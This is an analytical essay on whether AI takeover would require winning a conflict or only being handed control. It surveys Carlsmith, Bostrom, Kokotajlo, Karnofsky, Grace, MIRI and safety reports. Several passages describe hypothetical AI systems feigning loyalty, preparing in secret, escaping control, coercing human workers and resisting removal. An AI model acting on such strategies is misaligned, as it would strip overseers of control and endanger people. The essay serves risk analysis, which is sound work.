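# Whether AI takeover requires winning a conflict or only being handed control

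## The takeover argument and what it assumes about AI capability

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting power over civilisation against the will of the humans who held it. The fear is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for policymakers, recounts that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced versions of it. Philosophers and AI researchers have since developed it into an explicit argument, and much of the debate is over whether AI systems could beat humanity in a conflict. Some writers think this is the wrong question, because people will probably choose to give AI systems control of infrastructure, armed forces and the economy.

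An AI system could gain the ability to black out several cities by breaking into the software of an electricity grid's control room from elsewhere and hiding from the operators. It could also gain that ability if the company that owns the grid bought it, found that it balanced supply and demand better than the staff did, and over some years let it open and close the breakers without asking anyone. The first route requires the system to be good at hacking and staying hidden, and the defenders to fail, while the second only requires it to be good at running a grid.

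### The argument in five steps

Writers lay the takeover argument out in different ways, but most versions pass through these steps:

1. People build AI systems that are highly capable and that make plans in pursuit of goals.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned: their goals differ from those that their developers or users intended.
3. Power, in forms such as money, computing hardware and influence, helps with almost any goal, so misaligned systems will tend to seek it.
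4. AI systems that seek power will be able to gain and keep a decisive amount of it.
5. Humans are then disempowered: they lose the ability to shape their own lives or the course of civilisation.

Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a version of the argument with six premises, all about what will happen by 2070. The first describes a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The system also makes plans, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what it would gain by holding power over people. In the fourth premise, some such systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. In the fifth, this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The sixth, that this would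 be an existential catastrophe, is mostly a value judgement.

Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that all of them are true. He estimated this at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 raised the figure to more than 10 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on the fifth premise, that AI systems that seek power would get it. A reader who thinks this premise half as likely as Carlsmith does, and agrees with him about the rest, should halve the estimate.

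Critics have disputed every step, including the third, which rests on what Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularise the argument, called instrumental convergence. This is the idea that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the stronger claim that the agent will seek power, and from the much stronger claim that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would still not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

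Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do over a long task, but his logical point does not depend on it. That point also applies to both possible controllers of the grid, since a system the owner installed would still need some reason to use its position against people.

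### Could win, or will come to hold

Step 4, the capability premise, can be read in two ways. It could mean that AI systems would win a conflict with humanity, whether open or hidden. It could also mean that AI systems will hold decisive power at some point, however they get it, including being given it by people.

Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The term most naturally fits the view that takeover requires winning a conflict, because it suggests a contest in which someone pulls ahead in technology or strategy. But the definition doesn't rule out a lead that the other side has handed over. An AI system with modest military ability would be in a formidable position if several governments had put it in command of their forces.

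Carlsmith's text supports both readings. Many of the ways he lists for a misaligned system to gain power involve attack or evasion, such as hacking, secrecy, manipulation and weapons. How well these work depends on the opposition. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best human organisations, which will have AI tools of their own, and its hacking would have to beat the defences of its day. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", and he can imagine humans containing AI systems that have stolen money or seized infrastructure. But he also observes that an AI could control automated factories, weapons systems and electrical grids much more easily than ones that need human labour, and that much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by then. He adds that an AI's main route to power could rely heavily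 on peaceful means, such as selling people things they want.

He also does not require a single AI that rules the world. Chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human or institution rules the world now.

The word "capable" makes the two readings easy to confuse. In ordinary speech, a person is capable of something if they would succeed on trying, which depends on their position as well as their skill. A bank cashier needs less skill than a safecracker to empty the same safe. If AI systems lack skill, that is a reason to doubt that they could win a conflict, but they could still be handed control. Whether that happens depends on what companies, governments and armies decide to do, and on whether these institutions can later reverse their decisions.

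### Giving control away

*Handover* means people giving AI systems control over decisions or assets by choice, in one step or many. *Delegation* is the narrower case in which an AI system decides or acts on someone's behalf while that person keeps formal authority, as the grid company does as long as its board can still vote to remove the system. *Revocation* means taking delegated control back, both in law and in fact. An attempt at revocation can succeed in law but fail in fact. For example, the board might vote to remove the system and then discover that nobody on the staff remembers how to balance the grid by hand.

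A handover to which people consent is not a takeover as defined at the start, but it could become one if people later wanted their control back and the AI systems kept it. Some writers also count power that people gave freely as a takeover. Adam Bales (2025), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves the word for AI systems actively seizing power. Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, is narrower still, and says a system is trying to take over only if it chooses its plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about a takeover. An AI that came to run the economy by being useful, without planning to, would not have attempted a takeover under that rule.

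Formal authority is also a poor guide to who is in charge. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposed two terms. A *trust handoff* has happened when AI systems could take over if they tried, so people are relying on them not to try. A *decision handoff* has happened when AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if a human formally approves each one.

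Both kinds of handoff happen on a small scale in everyday programming. Suppose a programmer lets Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, write most of a codebase, and security tests indicate that the model could have planted vulnerabilities without the programmer noticing. The programmer makes a trust handoff by carrying on in the belief that it probably did not. The programmer makes a decision handoff by then no longer choosing file structures, stating only the overall goal, and pressing a key to accept whatever the model suggests unless it is obviously insane.

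Kokotajlo usually means the large versions, which come from *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by his group. In September 2027 of that story, many thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 work inside a leading AI company. They help run its network security, advise its leaders and are assigned to design their own successor. No human has formally given up control, but if Agent-4 is only pretending to be loyal, it and its descendants may well end up controlling the world. By July 2028, in a different branch of the story, an American system has negotiated and carried out a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The human committee it is bound to obey doesn't object. Whenever members objected in the past, the system patiently explained why they were wrong, and they ended up agreeing.

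Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king who lets a Grand Vizier run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier.

Kokotajlo expects the trust handoff to come before the handoff of decisions, possibly long before. In the branch of *AI 2027* that ends in takeover, chief executives and politicians keep giving orders, and the AIs keep obeying them, for months after humans have lost the ability to stop the takeover. For the opposite order to occur, AIs would have to make every important decision while human monitors and rival AIs kept them unable to seize power, which Kokotajlo finds hard to imagine.

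One commenter on the post found the term "trust handoff" slippery. All of a company's employees together could destroy it, and a whole working class acting at once could expropriate shareholders, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed off trust. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and asked for better terms. He had already said that both handoffs are matters of degree. For trust, the range runs from one AI that could take over easily to many rival systems that would all have to collude. The objection weakens any forecast that a trust handoff will happen in a given year, because nobody can check the forecast until the forecaster says how easy a takeover would have to be. The terms still help clarify the capability premise. A trust handoff is roughly the point at which "could win" becomes true if we count the AI's position as well as its skill, and a decision handoff is one way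 for AI systems to gain power while a human is still formally in charge.

### What people would lose

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment, which Step 5 treats as one. *Domination* is illegitimate power to get people to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has power over the players without dominating them, because they consent to it and it serves their interests. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives: to find food and shelter, form social connections and do things they find meaningful. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation. It goes further than the end of democracy, because even if one human dictator ran the world on a whim, a human would still be shaping it. People could presumably be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated, if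 they had no say in where civilisation went next but lived comfortably under AI systems that never coerced them.

Humans might also lose power without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could cause this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, in which voting, consumer choice and other levers of human influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state. This argument doesn't need step 3, because no AI has to plan the outcome. Objections about the motives of AI systems, such as Thorstad's, therefore don't apply to it.

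### Active and passive loss of control

Official assessments mostly use the phrase "loss of control" instead of "takeover". The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Control is lost when one or more general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

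That edition describes a *passive* form, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems. Either the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or people stop checking them because they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. The concern draws partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations complacently. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. In the *active* form, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves difficult to shut down. They may do so because somebody designed or instructed them to, or without anyone intending it. The 2025 edition spends most of its discussion on the active form and notes that researchers have studied the passive form particularly little.

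The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the distinction between active and passive loss of control, but mentions the passive form only in a footnote, which describes it as over-reliance on AI for decision-making or other important functions of society. The section covers only active scenarios. However, its changed definition of loss of control brings delegation closer to the centre, because it now requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". By that standard, a country might lose control of an AI that it could still switch off, if doing so meant months without electricity.

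The other change is in the list of conditions for a loss of control. The 2025 edition had two main conditions, that AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control and that they use them. The 2026 edition adds a third, the environment in which people deploy the system, which includes how critical the systems it touches are (energy grids are one example), what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. The 2025 edition had noted in passing that the capabilities an AI would need depend partly on whether it has access to critical infrastructure. So even an active loss of control may begin when somebody decides to delegate. The grid company's AI might run the breakers as intended for ten years while the staff forget how to do it, which is a passive loss of control, and then resist removal, which is an active one.

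Researchers still use this distinction but tend to study only one side of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates it and then concentrates on active, unintentional cases. The paper also describes a scale that grades a loss of control by its severity and by how hard its consequences are to interrupt. A severe loss is "bounded" if people can interrupt it and "strict" if it persists. When people have delegated control, the difference depends on whether they can successfully revoke it.

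*Takeover Not Required* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the bluntest case for looking harder at how AIs might be handed control. It predicts that powerful AIs will not need to seize control because humans will give it to them. To those who doubt that an AI could defeat humanity, the reply is that limits on its ability to win a fight do not matter if people give it control. For that to be right, people would have to give away enough control to be decisive and then be unable to take it back, and the AIs would need the abilities required to keep it.

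## The view that an AI would have to win a conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that an AI would win control in a conflict, although MIRI, which he co-founded, predicts that people will simply give powerful AIs control. In his version, the AI wins so quickly that there is hardly a fight. Sceptics usually reply that the AI would lose, because it has no hands, it runs on servers that people can switch off, and people have the weapons. Both sides think of takeover as a contest.

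Paul Scharre, who writes about AI and warfare at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in an interview with Science Focus that humans would lose a war with AI. He laughed at the question and wondered whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans. Kyle Munkittrick is less alarmed in Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, which discusses Skynet, the AI that launches a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Munkittrick points out that people first had to make two very irrational decisions: they connected Skynet to the nuclear arsenal as soon as they had built it, and they gave it a fleet of armed robots. Munkittrick argues that Skynet would have been stuck if they had kept it on a closed network.

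### Outthinking everyone

Bostrom described the contest in detail in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of the book's chapters, he picks out six skills that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He counts a skill as a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. This is a much higher bar than Carlsmith's, which was outperforming the best individual humans.

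An AI would not need all six skills at the start, because one that was very good at AI research could use that skill to acquire the others. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself. At some point it contributes more to this work than they do, and its intelligence rises very fast. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and escaping human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can oppose it.

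Whether this gives the AI a decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast it improves. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) reports that leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest competitors. A six-month lead matters little if progress takes decades, since the follower has nearly the same technology. But if an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, the follower may still be near human level when the leader is far past it.

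The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting view to the same guide, thought such a fast jump was unlikely. New technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves, and a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, its work would be equivalent to ten trillion dollars of spending, a modest share of world output.

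A reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole world. The project might only need to control the armies of the northern hemisphere, and it could steal what others produce. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to succeed in stealing the rest of the world's.

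Yudkowsky's view is more extreme. *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), his list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, begins by arguing that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. His example is AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He then argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would need only a modest channel to the outside world, such as internet access, to build overpowering capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. Such a system would give no sign of being misaligned until it was nearly certain of victory, so the first evidence of a conflict could be everyone dying at the same moment. He concludes that people get only one "critical try", because they can learn from mistakes with weaker systems but would not survive a mistake with one this capable.

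The example of Go supports the first of these claims better than the second. AlphaZero could play an enormous number of games in a day because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, whereas an AI building new machinery would have to experiment with real materials. Yudkowsky relies on analyses of what self-replicating molecular-scale machines could do in principle. Those analyses put a lower bound on what physics allows, but they don't establish how many failed experiments an AI would need before it could build such machines.

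Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* list the sceptics' questions addressed in the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", such as how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone, and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, says the contest "wouldn't even be close". The book also tells a story of how extinction might happen, but Yudkowsky and Soares offer it only as an example, as Astral Codex Ten noted in a review. Finding a hole in the story therefore doesn't refute their case, but the story also can't do much to persuade someone who doubts that any such plan would work.

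Readers of *The Problem*, an essay MIRI published in 2025, also disagreed mainly about speed in a long exchange. One commenter argued that AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security might exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. The superhuman systems would then arrive in a very different world from ours, and the commenter thought a three-year gap would make takeover about a third as likely.

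A defender of the essay replied with a story about a city raising a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, one day it will be strong enough to defeat the army, and everything the city has learned from the harmless young dragon must carry over correctly the first time. The commenter accepted that the grown dragon differs from the young one but denied that this alone makes failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that the lessons would fail, the defender would have to say which differences matter and why.

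### Outnumbering everyone

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat humanity without superhuman intelligence. He uses "defeat" to mean killing everyone, enslaving them or forcibly containing them. He imagines AIs that can do only what a skilled person working remotely from a computer can do, and argues that they could still defeat us because there would be so many of them.

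The estimate rests on the fact that training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level system will therefore own enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and assumes that training takes 10³⁰ of them. He assumes that one copy, working at about human speed, uses 10¹⁴ per second. Then:

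10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work.

The owner could use this computing power to run several hundred million copies, each working for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The AIs could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

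Karnofsky took his framework from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and chose values that fit a system arriving around 2036. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate and the same training run, there would be about 30 million copies. He notes that using all of the report's central assumptions would give a larger population than his, because they put the system's arrival later. His argument depends only on the population's rough size. He argues that we would have a serious problem if something with human skills and a population comparable to ours wanted to disempower us.

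He compares the AIs to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He answers the objection that people could unplug the servers by arguing that the AIs would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, just as would-be revolutionaries usually avoid isolated, doomed attacks on the government. He says the AIs would also try to secure property where they could run servers safely, for instance by recruiting human allies. He expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars have them too, and people still go from not fighting to fighting quite quickly.

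The weakest point is the assumption that the AIs are on the same side. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose, for the sake of argument, that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for another time. He relies on this supposition when he argues that rival companies and governments with their own AIs wouldn't balance each other. He says what matters is the total resources of AIs against those of humans, but that comparison is only the right one if the AIs side with each other. Grace's guide to Bostrom points out that copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different people controlled them and they never acted as a unit.

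The conflict Karnofsky describes also starts late. By default, he expects people to first create huge numbers of AIs and use them throughout the economy for profit, possibly giving them direct control of robots and weapons. He also considers a world where human-level AI runs on only a tiny share of computers. There he worries that a single AI could escape and copy itself onto the remaining hardware, which Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, compares to dry tinder waiting for a spark.

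### Whether intelligence brings power

Sceptics have questioned the link between intelligence and power since Bostrom's book came out. Bostrom argued that humans dominate other animals because of a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in a review that a much larger earlier increase had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead compare as an elephant does to a mouse, since elephants are more intelligent than mice but don't control them.

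Grace (2022) develops the objection further in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes almost entirely from the accumulated discoveries of millions of people and their ability to coordinate, rather than from his own intelligence. By the same reasoning, an AI somewhat smarter than a person would probably not match what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann.

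This argument is good against a single brilliant AI, but much weaker against the several hundred million AI workers Karnofsky describes, who would form a society of their own. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, which might put them in an even stronger position than is usually argued.

Her other points concern an AI's place in human society. A person's power depends on whether anyone employs them, listens to them or makes them president, and people may choose not to give AIs such positions. If AIs are not paid, their work enriches their owners. People would also have reason to distrust them. She adds that the AIs' opponents would be humans with the latest AI tools, which narrows any gap in ability. Karnofsky replies that those tools might side with the AIs.

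Grace also looks at how much intelligence helps people. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". These comparisons show that a modest advantage in intelligence often matters less than money or social standing, but they are weak evidence about a system as far beyond human intelligence as the one Yudkowsky has in mind.

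Grace also doubts that a takeover would usually be worth the effort. Ruling the universe would help with her romantic life, she says, but it is so expensive and difficult that it makes no sense as a step towards finding a partner. An AI would find it easier than she would, but the argument requires it to be so much easier that it goes from laughable to obviously the best move, and nobody has given good evidence for that. She still thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident of disaster.

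### Hands, factories and time

An AI that outwitted everybody would still have to get things built. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this point in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR. They discuss when AI will be "self-sufficient", meaning that AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. The systems would have to run the power plants, mine the quartz, make the chips and repair the robots that did all this. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

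Lee's pessimism comes from writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he had visited Starship, a company whose delivery robots carried lunch around a university campus. The robots worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. Humanoid robots are much harder, since they need hands as sensitive as ours and bodies that last for years without expensive repairs. Even after somebody builds a good prototype, Lee expects it would take ten to twenty years to get 100 million or a billion affordable ones into use.

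Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She thinks poor software limits these robots more than their bodies do. If that is right, the robots could become useful quickly as AI improves. She also thinks that AIs much more intelligent than people might skip robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines inspired by biology, as Yudkowsky expects. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably figure something out, but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

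Neither of them regards physical work as a permanent barrier, but they disagree about how long it would last. This matters a great deal to the conflict argument, because a slow build-up gives people time to notice what is happening. Grace similarly argues that scientific progress would be extremely fast only where thinking is the main bottleneck, which it isn't in medicine.

### The AI that kills its maintainers

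Even a successful attack might leave the AI worse off, since both sides can lose a conflict. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, takes Yudkowsky's image of everyone dying at once and asks what would happen to the AI afterwards. People run the power plants and make the spare parts. The specialised chips that AI systems run on last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI that killed these people would soon break down.

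The essay considers several ways out:

- The AI might work out how to do everything itself. But unless it had tested this, it would be betting its whole future on skills it had never used.
- It might test them first. Humans would find that much easier to spot than a hidden motive, because a machine that is learning to make computer chips or maintain its own power grid is hard to miss.
- It might enslave or persuade the people with the right skills. They are scattered around the world, so this would be harder than winning over a small group of its choice.
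- It might not care whether it survives. In that case it probably has no long-term goals, and so has less reason to seek power at all.

The last answer leaves a gap, as the essay acknowledges, because some people commit murder-suicide and an AI might too. One reader objected more broadly that the author had not tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and so had missed obvious ways to reduce them. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for longer than "zero days" and found the question of how much longer interesting.

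Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this kind of knowledge because it is profitable, and that very capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error.

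She guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population, and she would like someone to track that number. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI would have to coerce or recruit only a small group.

In a January 2026 post, Cotra agreed with the AI Impacts essay's central point that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out the last human. But she thought AIs could plausibly take over the world and stay firmly in control while they still depended on people for physical work. Kings, for example, ruled the peasants they depended on for food. The need for human maintainers is a much stronger reason to expect an AI to keep people alive, at least for a time, than to expect it not to rule them.

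### Which objections assume that the AI starts with nothing

Many of the sceptics' points describe an AI's starting position, which people can change. In the clearest case, Munkittrick argues that Skynet became dangerous because the military gave it weapons and robots, and advises readers not to worry until robots do all the work in the economy. That advice is sound for an AI that breaks out of a laboratory, but it is not very reassuring if companies and armies are steadily connecting AI to their machinery for their own reasons. In a later piece, Cotra imagines every country relying on a fully automated military, and says that AI systems could then take over trivially if they wanted to.

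The same goes for much of what Grace says about status. AIs that own nothing and have no say in anyone's decisions are badly placed to gain power, but only while people keep them in that position. Grace recognizes this in her sketch of a world where suspicion holds power-seeking AIs back, in which the constant danger is that they will persuade people to hand them power willingly. Her point about the effort and resources a takeover requires also weakens as an AI's position improves, since a system that already runs the ministries needs less of both. Christiano's 10,000-fold jump is what a team would need if it started with a billion dollars, and a team that already managed several national economies would need a smaller jump.

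Lee's point that physical work is slow still partly applies. An AI in charge of the world's factories would have to wait for them to build things. But it could wait safely, perhaps with people's help, and nobody would be racing to stop it.

Two objections are stronger. The first is that AI systems may not act together. If one company's system runs the electricity grid and another's commands the army, nobody has yet handed decisive power to a single agent, and the systems may have different goals or owners. Karnofsky's argument assumes that they would combine against people, and a sceptic can still ask why they would.

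If an AI depended on human workers, people would have some leverage over it even if it governed them, because they could refuse to work. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace people, with humans wearing cameras and earpieces and doing exactly what it told them. He estimates that it would need tens of millions of them. He doesn't think people would put up with this, or at least he hopes they wouldn't.

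## The view that people will hand over control without a fight

Writers who expect a handover think people will ask an AI for help, find that the help is good, and come back with a bigger problem. This is more ordinary than what Lee pictured, which was people taking orders from an AI they never chose. People may have little choice if their rivals are doing the same, but the AI doesn't have to defeat anyone. Writers who expect a handover disagree about whether the AI must want power for people to lose theirs.

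### How the most capable system might come to run the economy

MIRI published *Takeover Not Required* in March 2025, in a series that presents the views of individual authors, not those of the institute. The essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all intellectual capacities. It predicts that such systems will probably end up running important parts of the economy and infrastructure, and will then be able to commandeer them for their own purposes.

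This view starts from the claim that people connect useful AI to anything that makes money or saves lives. In 2016 Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 per cent. People soon treat a gain like that as the baseline. Developers trained their models on the internet and let them write and run code, often with only token oversight, while customers rushed to connect the models to every tool and database they had. Safety researchers had earlier debated how strictly developers would confine a powerful AI, and some had imagined a machine cut off from all networks, with a single text channel to trusted staff.

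People mostly use the best AI system they can find or afford, and switch when a better one appears. AI itself makes switching cheaper, because it can convert old data and rebuild old software. So the more powerful and flexible a system is, the more widely people will tend to use it. Any system that could threaten all of humanity would have to be among the most powerful, so the essay concludes that it would already be running many parts of the economy when it became dangerous.

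The observation about confinement is correct and is a good answer to sceptics who picture a dangerous AI on a closed network, but the rest of the argument is weaker.

The most widely used AI system may not be the best one. A company with simple paperwork will buy the cheapest model that can do it. A developer may keep its strongest system for its own research, as the company in *AI 2027* does with Agent-4. The organisations with the most important machinery are often slow to change it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, points out that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave software unpatched for years or even decades, because their systems have to run without interruption, the software's developer may have gone out of business, or a newer version may not work with the rest of the equipment. Operators who can't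 install security fixes for these reasons are also unlikely to adopt the best new model as soon as it is released.

A defender of the essay could answer that customers often rent AI over the internet, so the supplier can replace the model behind a service overnight. A new system might then take over all of its predecessor's roles on the day it is released. This is a good reply where customers accept automatic upgrades. But between training and release, the most capable system in the world would still run nothing outside its developer's buildings. To gain power, it would have to break out or wait for its release.

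Wide use of a model also doesn't put it in command. A model could draft letters in every ministry of a government without having the authority to send one. Its copies would work for different customers, with different instructions and access. According to the essay, the field may always be divided among rival models, but each leading company intends to build one system that does everything better than any human or any other AI. The fact that several companies intend this is poor evidence that one will succeed alone, and if two succeed at about the same time, the field will still be divided.

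Even scattered copies pose some danger. Because they share the same training, they may also share the same unwanted goals, which might lead them to act alike without communicating. The harm they could do would depend on how many of them had the authority to move money, electricity or weapons. The essay gives good reason to think that a dangerous AI would start with far more access than the one in Yudkowsky's story, but it doesn't establish that this access would be decisive.

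### The two trading firms

The essay argues that people who insist on understanding their AIs will lose to people who don't. This is its reply to the suggestion that people might connect AI to everything and still watch it closely. It gives the example of two investment firms that use equally powerful AIs to guide their day trading. The first has a team study every recommendation before acting on it. The team asks the AI to explain itself, and if the explanation is unclear, the team examines the code and runs simulations. The second firm does what its AI recommends. Once trading AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm makes much more money because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

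Some invented numbers show how much work the word "reliably" does here. Suppose the average recommended trade earns $100. The careful firm gets through 10 trades a day and earns $1,000, before paying its team. The other firm makes 1,000 trades and earns $100,000. Now suppose that one recommendation in 10,000 is a disaster, which the careful team would always catch. If *L* is the cost of a disaster, then, roughly:

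average profit on an unchecked trade = $100 − *L* ÷ 10,000

If a disaster costs $100,000, the unchecked firm still earns about $90 a trade and remains far ahead. At $1 million it breaks even. At $2 million it loses an average of $100,000 a day, and the slow firm with the expensive team survives. So competition rewards blind trust only where errors are rare and cheap enough, or where somebody else pays for them.

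Firms usually find out how reliable a system is by using it. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update, and needed a rescue within days. The program was nothing like a modern AI, but the firm had let it trade faster than anyone could check its trades.

The example also leaves out a third firm, which would trade at full speed but stop automatically when its losses reached a set limit. It would earn almost as much as the second firm. Its staff would not know why the AI had made a particular trade, but they would have limited the damage it could do. Such a limit works well in trading because mistakes soon show up as lost money, but it would work badly for an AI that advised a government on its schools, where a mistake might take fifteen years to appear.

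Another reason the essay gives to expect oversight to fail is that people won't be able to follow what the best systems are doing. A dog with a stomach ache couldn't guess that the cure involves antibiotics from an Amazonian fungus, scalpels of German steel and microscopes designed in Japan. A superintelligent system's plan for curing all cancers would probably look just as strange to us. People only need such a system for problems they can't solve themselves, so they should expect not to understand some of its solutions.

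That is plausible, but people can often check a result without understanding how it was produced. A hospital can test a drug on patients whether a chemist or an AI designed it. The tests take years, and a company could reach the market first by skipping them, but governments forbid every company from selling untested drugs, so none gains by skipping the tests. The trading firms in the example have no such rule. A government could impose one on all the firms in its territory, but no authority can impose one on rival governments and their armies. The essay's lesson is therefore more convincing about states than about companies.

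### Companies and armies under pressure

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their paper, they advise states to use threats of sabotage to deter each other from racing for AI dominance, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI. They also briefly describe what they call the "erosion of control", in which dependence on AI could lead to more dependence.

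Hendrycks and colleagues describe people giving up control to AI through small decisions, "each justified by time saved or costs reduced". In their account, AI systems first write emails and handle administrative tasks, then run complex projects, whole departments and supply chains too large for anyone to manage. As AI speeds up business, firms need more of it to compete, and the people overseeing it mostly find that they can't keep up. Managers who refuse to rely on AI fall behind, so companies replace them with AI, although nobody set out to surrender authority. In time people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and essential services depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be like switching off the power grid. Armies also come to rely on AI, because a force without it would be no match for one that had it.

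This account has an advantage over MIRI's because it doesn't require everybody to use the one best system. It would apply equally to a thousand different AIs from fifty suppliers, provided that the economy as a whole could no longer run without them. It also better explains why firms stop checking. MIRI's second firm chooses speed over understanding, but a manager in this economy could insist on understanding and still be unable to get it, because suppliers, customers and regulators all act as fast as their machines do.

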